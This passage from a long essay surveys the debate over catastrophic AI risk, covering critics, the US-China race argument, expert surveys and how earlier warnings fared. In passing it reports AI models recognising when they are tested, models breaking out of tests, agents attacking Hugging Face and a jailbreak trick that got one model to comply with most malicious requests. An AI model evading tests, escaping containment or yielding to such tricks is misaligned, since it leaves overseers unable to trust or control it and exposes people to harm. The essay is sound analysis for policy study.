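These results follow from the model's assumptions, including that a more intelligent agent cannot invent a quicker test. Still, the distinction is a good reason to doubt stories in which an AI invents a new physical weapon over a weekend. It is a much weaker reason to doubt rapid progress in software, and Luuk himself says that purely digital work largely escapes the bottleneck. A system also doesn't need an endless explosion to become dangerous, since a few quick doublings might take it past the point where people can correct it.

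El Louadi (2025) makes the boldest claim about evidence in *Humanity in the Age of AI*. He looked for three things that the catastrophic scenarios require: sustained recursive self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness, and lethal misalignment that nobody can fix. He found none of them as of November 2025, 60 years after the mathematician I. J. Good first described an intelligence explosion, and concluded that people should become more sceptical. But for nearly all of those 60 years no machine could do any AI research, so the lack of examples is weak evidence about what happens when one can.

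Some of his supporting evidence is poor even for 2025. He points out that his curve of AI progress shows no sudden acceleration, but he calculated the curve from the growth in computing power, not from measured results. His formula assumes smooth improvement, so the curve could not have shown AI speeding up its own development. He also infers diminishing returns from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark on which annual gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose almost fivefold. But MMLU scores cannot go above 100%, so models that already answer most of the questions correctly have few points left to gain.

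His claim about self-improvement has also held up poorly, given the acceleration that Amodei described in 2026. Self-improvement has begun, though it is not yet sustained or autonomous. People still direct AI research, and the rejected papers show that agents could not yet do open-ended research by themselves. Strategic awareness has also begun to appear, as models increasingly recognise tests. Lethal misalignment that nobody can fix would be the catastrophe itself rather than a precursor of it.

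### Distraction from present harms

Other critics object mainly to how much attention the warnings receive. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* disputes, urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI was already doing harm. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords considered the apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it could not rule out a catastrophe.

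Coxon's resignation revived the complaint. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, welcomed Coxon's account of what people inside the companies think but argued that a constant focus on the end of the world had made AI's real harms worse. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that science fiction is fine as a side conversation but "very, very harmful" once it dominates. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) argues that words like "superintelligent" misdirect public concern and policy. According to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), LeCun says a small proportion of high-school students are depressed because they have read that AI will cause human extinction.

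In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three experiments, with 10,800 people in total, that tested whether warnings of extinction crowd out other concerns about AI. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They divided each sample into four groups. One read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The items were real headlines and opening lines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in the writing would not affect the answers.

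Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how great their impact would be. Not every study asked all three questions, but the June study did. The warnings raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risk by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the May study, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the result fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The difference disappeared in the larger June study, where every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

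This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or lost jobs. It does not settle whether warnings divert legislators from those problems, which matters most for policy. Someone filling in a survey can give every risk a high score, but a legislature has limited hearing time and staff. The participants also read five short items, whereas legislators face months of headlines and lobbying. A better test would track how committees divided their time before and after a wave of warnings. Hoes herself concluded cautiously, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that debate about long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

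The two agendas also overlap, since independent audits, reports of serious incidents and better-defended hospitals would help against both present harms and catastrophic ones. They conflict most over measures aimed only at future systems, such as a cap on training, and over who gets to hold powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that restricting advanced models to a few trusted companies would concentrate power, which they regard as one of the more serious dangers of AI.

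### Who gains from fear, and who from reassurance

Andreessen explained the politics of AI with an analogy to Prohibition borrowed from the economist Bruce Yandle. Baptists supported bans on alcohol because they sincerely believed drink was harmful, while bootleggers supported them because they profited when legal sales were banned. In Andreessen's version, people who sincerely fear AI are the Baptists, and company leaders who would profit from rules that keep out competitors are the bootleggers. El Louadi makes the same charge of regulatory capture, arguing that the leading firms present themselves as the only ones responsible enough to be trusted with the technology.

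Regulation can favour large firms because a fixed cost takes a smaller share of their revenue. A licence that costs $20 million a year would take 0.04% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, but 20% of the revenue of one that earns $100 million. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for bureaucracy. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. That answers the worry about cost, but not the worry that large firms support regulation to gain an advantage. Lawmakers can reduce that advantage by exempting small developers, so a company's support for such an exemption is useful evidence of its sincerity.

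AI companies' commercial interests do not all favour warning of extinction, as LeCun's own remarks show. In May 2026 he said that AI chief executives have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell", according to Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026). In October he told Forlini that their talk of extinction was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Both remarks can be true, because investors are attracted by boasts about a product's power but not by warnings that it may kill them. A profit motive therefore explains the boasts much better than it explains the warnings. A real slowdown would also delay the products that the companies are relying on to pay for their computers.

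People who offer reassurance have money at stake too. Huang, who dismisses the warnings, runs Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used to train advanced AI. A slowdown could reduce Nvidia's sales, and the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would put nearly all of its best chips under supervision. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, which strict rules could burden. When LeCun argued in 2024 that keeping AI "under lock and key" was more dangerous than releasing it openly, he worked for Meta, which released its own models openly. He now chairs AMI Labs, a company he founded to build an alternative to LLMs. His view that LLMs are limited and that a different design would be safer is also a reason to invest in AMI Labs.

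None of this shows that any of them is insincere or mistaken. LeCun held similar views about LLMs before he had a company to promote, and Amodei could have sold Claude without mentioning extinction. People with less to gain also disagree. Neither Hinton nor Jordan runs an AI company, but Hinton fears superintelligence and Jordan calls it science fiction.

A speaker's motive matters most where outsiders can't check the claim, for example when a company describes an unreleased model or an investor predicts that a rule will destroy an industry. Statements against the speaker's own interest deserve the most trust. While he was chief AI scientist at a company that built LLMs, LeCun conceded that they were not controllable. OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that their own models had broken out of tests.

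## The case that falling behind is the greater danger

Someone can accept every warning about AI and still oppose slowing down if they think a rival that kept going would be more dangerous than the technology. Their argument holds only if leadership in AI brings lasting economic and military power, safety rules would cause a country to lose that leadership, and the winner is best placed to make the technology safe.

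None of these arguments is a claim that the risk is small. They depend on how much a slowdown would change each risk. Suppose it would cut the chance of losing control of AI from 10% to 7%, but raise the chance that a hostile power comes to dominate the world from 20% to 30%. Anyone who thought the two outcomes equally bad should then oppose the slowdown, despite the 10% risk of losing control, while anyone who thought losing control more than about 3.3 times as bad should support it.

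### Why a lead might matter so much

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) sets out the argument more fully than most. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and the company fears that powerful AI will remove this limit. It also expects the political system that produces the most advanced AI to shape the rules for its use. A government could deploy a new targeting or drone-swarm coordination capability within weeks, and AI would speed up its research into chips, biotechnology and materials.

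Anthropic's example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had it. The blog Noahpinion adds that hacking has no equivalent of the mutually assured destruction that deters nuclear war. It also allows that defenders might find and repair the flaws first. Some evidence supports this, since Mythos Preview helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025.

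The weakest part of this premise is the claim that the power would last. Anthropic itself says the contest has no finish line, and a country that falls a few months behind in such a contest can catch up. Anthropic argues that leads compound because more computing power allows more experiments, which produce better methods, and because AI increasingly does the research itself. But faster recursive self-improvement would also leave everyone less time to make the systems safe, even as it made a short lead more valuable.

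ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* likens Anthropic's confidence to religious dogma. That is fair criticism of the company's forecast that whoever builds advanced AI first will set its norms, but less fair to its claims about chips, for which it cites production figures.

### Vance, Sacks and Huang

People in the technology industry made this argument before it became White House policy. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called for an American "sprint to superintelligence" in a 2024 report, according to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026). The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington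 an AI race*.

Vice President J. D. Vance took a similar message to the Paris summit three weeks later. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said the future would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not "by hand-wringing about safety". He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The day before, he had held a sword that belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, who fought in the American Revolution. He compared AI to such weapons, which are dangerous in the wrong hands but serve liberty and prosperity in the right ones.

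Vance said that not all concerns about safety should "go out the window", and he promised to keep American AI and chips away from adversaries. Like Andreessen, he told governments to be suspicious when a dominant company asks for safety rules. His example of a harmful rule was the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, which he said burdened small firms with endless legal costs and led some companies to block European users. This is a reasonable objection to rules that apply to everyone, but a weaker one to testing a handful of frontier models, which would not delay power plants or chip factories.

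In June 2026 David Sacks, who had by then left his post as the White House's "AI czar", warned that overregulation could cost America an advantage of only six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). With a lead that short, it matters whether a rule causes a single delay or a lasting slowdown. If testing delayed every American model by a month, a six-month lead would shrink to five months and stay there. If a rule made American progress 10% slower, a six-month lead would shrink by 1.2 months a year and be gone in five years, assuming the two countries had been advancing at the same rate. Pre-deployment testing is closer to the first case, and a cap on research is closer to the second. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the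 race by perhaps 1% to 2%.

Jensen Huang's version of the argument is more about using AI widely than inventing it first. On 24 July 2026 he published Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which 24 other companies and organisations signed. The signatories argued that American leadership would depend less on any one frontier model than on whether AI spread through factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms. Open-weight models make this cheaper, and the signatories warned that premature restrictions on them could drive innovation overseas.

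The letter's signatories conceded that open-weight models carry "real and distinct risks", because developers cannot control them after release and modified versions are hard to trace. Their case does not rely on Huang's view that talk of the end of humanity is nonsense. They argued that defenders need models as capable as those of attackers, and that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. The signatories also had a commercial interest in the matter, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* points out that none of them sells access to a closed frontier model.

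Anthropic wants to keep the best AI out of a rival's hands, but Huang's letter is a poor argument for that, because a Chinese laboratory or the Chinese army could download these models too. The letter also gives a different account of safety, in which models become safer because many people can inspect and repair them, whoever is ahead.

### Slowing down only as far as the lead allows

Amodei accepts much of the race argument but would give up part of the lead for safety. He wrote in September that a slowdown among democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* (2026). To protect that lead, he wants tighter controls on advanced chips, model theft and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Huang's co-signatories defend distillation as a normal technique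 and want the law to deal only with its misuse. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The News International that Amodei also differs from Altman and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who see the race as mainly economic.

The condition is stricter than it sounds. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two to study current models, but if Sacks is right about the lead, the United States could slow down by nine months at most before China caught up. The rest of the extra time would have to come from a longer lead or a Chinese slowdown. Anthropic argued in May that closing loopholes in the chip controls and stopping distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

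Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the US's real advantage over China is its much greater supply of computing power. The US could give up some of its lead in research, match China's pace with a fraction of its own computers, and use the rest for safety, security and running AI across the economy. He also calls the lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal or copy American models overnight, and says AI companies are not on track to protect themselves against a foreign state. A slowdown would give them time to improve their security.

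Some supporters of the race reject even a conditional slowdown. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with Trump that whoever wins AI wins. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues instead that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Anthropic argues that talks are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. A large lead would give American negotiators something to bargain with, but it would also give China a reason to suspect that safety was a pretext for holding it back. Chan says that the link between export controls and safety has already made China reluctant to discuss either.

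### When both sides deregulate

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the Peking University law professor Abiri (2025) argues that dropping safety rules to win the AI race fails even as a national security strategy. He says that AI capabilities spread between countries within months, so a government that dismantles its safeguards gives up lasting protection for a brief advantage. He expects the damage to grow over time, from cyberattacks and disinformation to biological weapons and finally to systems that nobody can control. Each country's deregulation also pressures its rival to deregulate. If both do so, neither gains on the other and both live with more dangerous technology.

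Abiri also denies that regulation slows innovation much. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that environmental standards created carmakers such as Tesla and BYD. This is the weakest part of his case, because electric cars were themselves a way to meet environmental standards, whereas a test for dangerous abilities does not create a new product in the same way.

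Supporters of the race can accept that both countries would be safer if both regulated, but reply that neither can make that happen alone. If the United States kept its rules and China did not, Americans would still be exposed to Chinese models. Fast diffusion also weakens Abiri's argument, because an American rule that kept a dangerous ability off the market might delay it by only a few months. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories often publish such models as open weights, and users can then remove any safeguards.

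That reply is convincing for dangers that cross borders, but much less so for accidents at home. China played no part in the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, so better containment in the United States could have prevented it. Such failures also slow the leader down. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. A rule that prevented such failures might make up for some of the delay it caused.

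### A race between nations or a global market

Milton Mueller of the Internet Governance Project thinks it is wrong to describe the AI industry in terms of national winners. American and Chinese engineers both drive progress, he argues, and customers pick what suits them from either country. The supply chain for chips runs through South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and China. The effects of AI, good and bad, therefore cross national borders, and he believes that competition and open markets are, on the whole, benefiting every society. An American factory benefits from running a cheap Chinese model, even though an American company lost the sale.

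Usage patterns support him. According to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, the most popular model among users of the programming tool Cursor changed almost every month in 2025. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies, were Chinese. When customers switch this easily, the first company to arrive seems unlikely to hold the market for long.

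The race side's best answer is that military power does not work like a market. A government can use a model before it goes on sale, and Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview. Governments can also close the market. Mueller describes how the United States restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, and the company suspended them for everyone until the government lifted the ban. Foreign businesses that relied on the models lost access overnight because of a decision in Washington. Mueller's objection therefore weakens the claim that a country must have the leading AI companies to become rich, but it does not remove the fear of depending on a hostile power.

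### A lead over rivals without control of the technology

Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But in *The Race to What?* (2026), he asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when power also depends on factories, energy, alliances and logistics. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of these.

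The most valuable lead would also be the hardest to use, which is a serious problem for the argument. People may be able to control a model that is slightly better than its rivals, but it would bring only a modest advantage. A superintelligence could be decisive, but nobody yet knows how to control one. Vance's comparison with Lafayette's sword fails because the danger of a sword depends on who holds it, whereas an AI agent can act in ways that nobody intended.

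Supporters of the race argue that someone will build these systems anyway, and that American companies are more careful. Anthropic reports that, as of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. When American government testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. This is good evidence that American companies do more to prevent misuse, but little evidence that they could control a superintelligence, because refusing a user's request is a different problem from keeping a system from pursuing its own aims.

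They also answer that a lead gives the leader more time. Anthropic argues that in a close race, companies are more likely to release models without proper testing, and governments are more reluctant to regulate them. A comfortable lead would ease that pressure, though not the pressure that American companies put on one another. It would make AI safer only if the leader used the time for safety work. A government could refuse to slow down when it is six months ahead because the lead is too short, then refuse again at 24 months because the lead is too valuable to lose. If the purpose of leading is to make AI safe, a government has reason to decide in advance how much of its lead to give up. Amodei comes closest to doing so in his version of the argument.

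## Expert estimates, and how earlier warnings turned out

The likelihood of a disaster partly determines how much of a lead is worth giving up, and both sides quote experts on it. Hinton and Hubinger have offered their own figures. Other researchers have collected estimates from thousands of people, and the typical answers of different groups range from about 0.1% to 20%. That spread reflects real disagreement, but also how the question was worded and who chose to answer.

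### What AI researchers expect

The most quoted figure comes from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. In October 2023, AI Impacts, a California research group, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues, about 15% of those it invited. The group asked them to imagine machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". About 38% of them gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance.

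The median answer was 5%, and 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, so the 38% figure does not mean that 38% expected extinction. Nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. VentureBeat reported that one in ten respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 25% or more.

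The 38% figure also assumes that somebody builds such machines. Scher and colleagues state this condition when they cite the figure, but it is easy to leave out. A respondent who put the risk at 10% if such machines are built, and the chance of their being built this century at 50%, would put the risk from them this century at 5%.

AI Impacts also asked about AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Depending on the version of the question, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. The median answer was 5% for a version covering extinction or disempowerment from AI by any route, and 10% for one covering only cases in which people could not control the AI. The first version includes those cases, so they cannot be more likely than the whole. AI Impacts assigned respondents to the versions at random, so the two groups' answers should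 have been much more consistent. The second version probably drew higher estimates because naming a mechanism made the disaster easier to picture.

Journalists also make errors. IFLScience called the 5% the "mean prediction", but it was the median. The mean was higher, about 16%, because a minority gave very high figures. Both numbers correctly summarize the same answers, so a campaigner can cite either.

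Wording affected the dates even more. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was instead about every occupation becoming fully automatable, the 50% date was 2116. This 69-year gap is hard to defend, because occupations consist of tasks. Since the 2022 survey, the first date had moved 13 years closer and the second 48 years closer. Respondents evidently had no settled view, at least about dates.

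Of the researchers contacted, 85% did not reply. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the researcher who has led all four rounds of the survey argues that people underrate its methods because of misunderstandings. The low response rate does not prove that the results are biased, but they could be substantially biased. The true share of researchers answering 10% or more would be about 6% instead of 38% if none of the nonrespondents would have given such an answer, and 91% if all of them would have. Neither extreme is believable. If nonrespondents were half as likely as respondents to give such an answer, the share would be 22%, which is still high for a question about extinction.

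*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports more alarming estimates, but on a much broader question. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland consulted 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answer, see a summary of the group's answers and may then revise their own. The experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if things went on as usual. Even with what the researchers called pragmatic mitigations, the chance stayed above 10% for five risks, including cyberattacks and weapons, and above 5% for all 24.

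The definition of "catastrophic" explains much of this. A harm qualified if it could kill more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or do comparable intangible damage. Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage in 2005, would have met the cost threshold. The 24 categories also overlap, which makes the figures hard to combine. If 18 risks of 10% were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If one event would cause all of them, the chance could be as low as that of the largest single risk, 21.5%. The estimates are useful for ranking dangers, which was their purpose, but they provide very little information about the risk of extinction.

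International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) reported in its headline that one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities. The underlying figure, 21.5%, was the estimated probability of catastrophic harm from such capabilities, not the share of experts who thought them possible. Readers would have concluded that four in five experts saw no danger.

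Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This is better evidence about policy than a probability would be, because respondents had to weigh the danger against the downsides of a slowdown. But "slowing or stopping" groups Amodei's position with Yudkowsky's. The answers also combine respondents' views on the size of the risk with their views on how much to give up to reduce it, so a respondent could favour a slowdown while putting the chance of extinction at 1%.

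### Forecasters who argued with each other

People who publish papers about AI are not necessarily good at estimating probabilities, so in 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that brought subject specialists together with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting political and economic events. After the 169 participants had exchanged arguments for months, the AI specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. For AI killing at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12% and about 2%, respectively.

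In the spring of 2023 the institute followed up by recruiting 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, to spend eight weeks reading, questioning one another and looking for the source of their disagreement. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The final medians still differed by a factor of more than 160.

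The organisers chose these people because they disagreed, so the exercise cannot show how common either view is. The sceptics had heard the arguments at length, so ignorance of them cannot be the main reason for their low figures. They also did not think AI was harmless. When the institute asked about a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median was about 30% and the worried group's about 40%. Much of the dispute was over how soon such things could happen and how bad they would be.

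Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions whose answers were known within months or a few years. No one has a track record of predicting human extinction, and no one could be rewarded for predicting it correctly. Careful forecasting habits probably still help somewhat. Scepticism about dramatic change usually serves forecasters well, but it is less reliable when the technology is changing fast.

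### Where the arguments part

Koçak and colleagues looked for the source of the disagreement without bringing the disputants together. They analysed 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an American interview programme, released between April 2018 and March 2026. They used three language models together to reduce what each guest said about AI to a conclusion and its supporting premises, including those the guest left unstated. Two people checked 200 of these reconstructed arguments against the source material and had no reservations about 196.

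The guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The models compared almost every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one, making 9,182 pairs, and classified 82% of the pairs as having incompatible conclusions. They then searched each of those pairs for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the two speakers settled all the others.

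The table compares each kind of premise's share of all premises with its share of the root disagreements. The comparison is needed to interpret the result, because speakers who mostly state facts will disagree about some facts by chance alone. Definitions make up the small remainder.

| Kind of premise | Example from the debate | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
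| Cause | Good AI systems could contain a rogue one | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Fact | Countermeasures have followed past breakthroughs | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | Human extinction is unacceptable | 16.6% | 11.1% |

So causes and forecasts account for about two-thirds of the root disagreements. Facts account for one in five, about half of what their share of the premises would predict, and some of those may be about things neither side could look up. When Koçak and colleagues compared LeCun with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks superintelligence can never be made permanently safe, the one factual disagreement at the root was whether the history of countermeasures applies to a disaster that nobody could recover from, which neither man could settle by looking it up. They agreed about the state of the technology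 and about how bad extinction would be.

Across all the guests, the most common pessimistic argument was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. The most common optimistic argument was that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Progress since 2018 bears directly on this argument. Another optimistic argument, that AI lacks the drives evolution gave to animals, does not depend on how fast AI advances.

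One interviewer chose the guests, so they are not a representative sample of experts. The method also pairs people who spoke years apart, so it can match an optimist from 2018 with a pessimist from 2026 who knew far more about what AI could do. If anything, that should have produced more disagreement about facts, which makes the low share of such disagreement more striking. The institute's adversarial collaboration used a completely different method and also traced the dispute to forecasts and beliefs about causes, with little sign of a moral conflict.

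If that is right, telling sceptics about the latest model will often fail to persuade them, because they already accept what it can do. Research on causes might persuade them, as might the passage of time. Koçak and colleagues worry that the dispute could become fixed as one of political identity before either does.

### Four earlier warnings

Critics of AI risk warnings often say that people have heard similar warnings before. The table lists the earlier warnings they cite most, and one that defenders cite.

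| Warning | What it said | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | A text generator could be misused on a large scale if released | Failed for GPT-2, partly borne out by later models |
| Pause letter, 2023 | Companies were racing to build systems they could not reliably control, which might end in loss of control | Race borne out, loss of control untested |
| Election deepfakes, 2024 | AI fakes could swing elections | Failed for 2024 |
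| Biological weapons, 2023 onwards | AI would soon help far more people to mount an attack | Untested in the world, mixed results in trials |

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs, and withheld the full version because it feared people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 did not lead to the widespread misuse OpenAI had feared.

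GPT-2 probably caused no wave of fakes because it wrote too badly to be of much use to a fraudster, not because OpenAI staged its release. In August 2019, while OpenAI was still holding back the full model, two computer science graduates published a copy they had trained themselves. Anyone could use it, and no wave of fakes followed. The kind of harm OpenAI had warned about came with later models, which write much better. Bengio and colleagues describe well-documented use of AI-generated content in scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, though nobody has good data on how common it is.

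The open letter of March 2023, organised by the Future of Life Institute, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No large laboratory is known to have done so. The letter gave no date for a disaster, so the uneventful months that followed do not refute it, though critics sometimes say they do. It claimed that companies were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could understand or reliably control. Musk signed the letter and founded an AI company that same year, which lends some support to the claim about a race. Three years later, *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by 1,386 employees by the latest count, described the same competitive pressure from inside the companies.

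The letter's request has held up less well than its diagnosis. Developers have trained many models far more powerful than GPT-4, and none has caused a catastrophe. Anyone who thought that the next generation of models would be uncontrollable was wrong. Amodei wants a slowdown now, but thinks that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little. The fear of an eventual loss of control remains untested, since everybody agrees that the systems in question do not exist yet.

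The warning about elections was more specific. In January 2024, with billions of people about to vote, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation, including the AI-generated kind, as the most serious global risk of the next two years. Some fakes did appear, including calls that month that imitated President Biden's voice and told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. But Narayanan and Kapoor examined 78 cases of AI use in that year's elections, found no deceptive intent in half of them, and judged that most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during major elections.

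The case that precautions helped is stronger here. American regulators banned AI-generated voices in unsolicited robocalls within weeks of the New Hampshire incident, and OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of American candidates in the month before the November election. But propagandists could easily have found free image generators without such restrictions. Low demand probably limited the use of fakes, since a convincing fake is only one of many ways to mislead voters, and most voters have already made up their minds. Fakes could still have a larger effect in a later election, when they are cheaper and more convincing.

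Warnings about biological weapons matter most for the argument about catastrophe, and researchers have tested them with controlled experiments. In July 2023 Amodei told the US Senate that within two to three years AI could greatly widen the range of people able to carry out a large-scale biological attack. That period has passed without a publicly known attack of this kind, but his prediction was about who could carry one out, and people might have that ability without having used it.

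Anthropic's own trial, published in May 2025 with its Claude Opus 4 model, gave some evidence of such an ability. The company asked small groups of people to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon over two days. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, compared with 63% for those who also had the model. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model crossed its danger threshold, and released it with stricter safeguards. But someone who writes a much better plan may still be unable to carry it out.

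*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested the practical part. In the summer of 2025, researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The tasks were harmless but together resembled the work of building a virus from genetic material. The core sequence was completed by 5.2% of those with language models and 6.6% of those without. These percentages represent about four and five people, far too few to tell whether the models helped.

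The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, though this just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.6. The trial is good evidence against the claim that the models of mid-2025 turned beginners into competent virologists, but it cannot rule out a moderate benefit. It also tested models that are now more than a year old, and it did not include people who already had some training, who might gain more.

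The biological case also shows why it is hard to tell whether a precaution averted harm. Several companies added safeguards in 2025 because of these fears. If nobody uses their models to make a weapon, the safeguards may have worked, nobody capable may have tried, or the models may never have been good enough to help. It is easier to judge a precaution when one party takes it and another does not, as with GPT-2 and its copy. Open-weight models may in time provide such a comparison for biology, since users can remove their safeguards, but the evidence might come from an actual attack.

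A poor record should still lower confidence in the next warning of the same type, and the predictions in two of these four warnings mostly did not come true. In both cases, people saw that a model had a real ability and assumed it would soon be misused, without asking whether criminals or propagandists needed it. Anyone predicting a wave of attacks from a new model should have to answer that question. The record is less informative about loss of control, where the danger does not depend on a willing criminal.

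### The record on the speed of progress

Forecasts of what AI would be able to do, by contrast, have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though only slightly. In Todd's view, a listener who took a chief executive's "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

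Todd writes about the arrival of human-level AI and had argued in March 2025 that it might come by 2030, so he had a stake in the result. But he also scored his own forecasts, and they were too slow as well. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% by 2030. AI had reached 94% by September 2026. Most members of the forecasting panel he had joined expected AI to manage three-hour programming tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it did in April.

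The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts repeated its survey with more than 1,000 researchers. Their median guess was that it would take until about 2054 for AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar reward each. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. A Google DeepMind model reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

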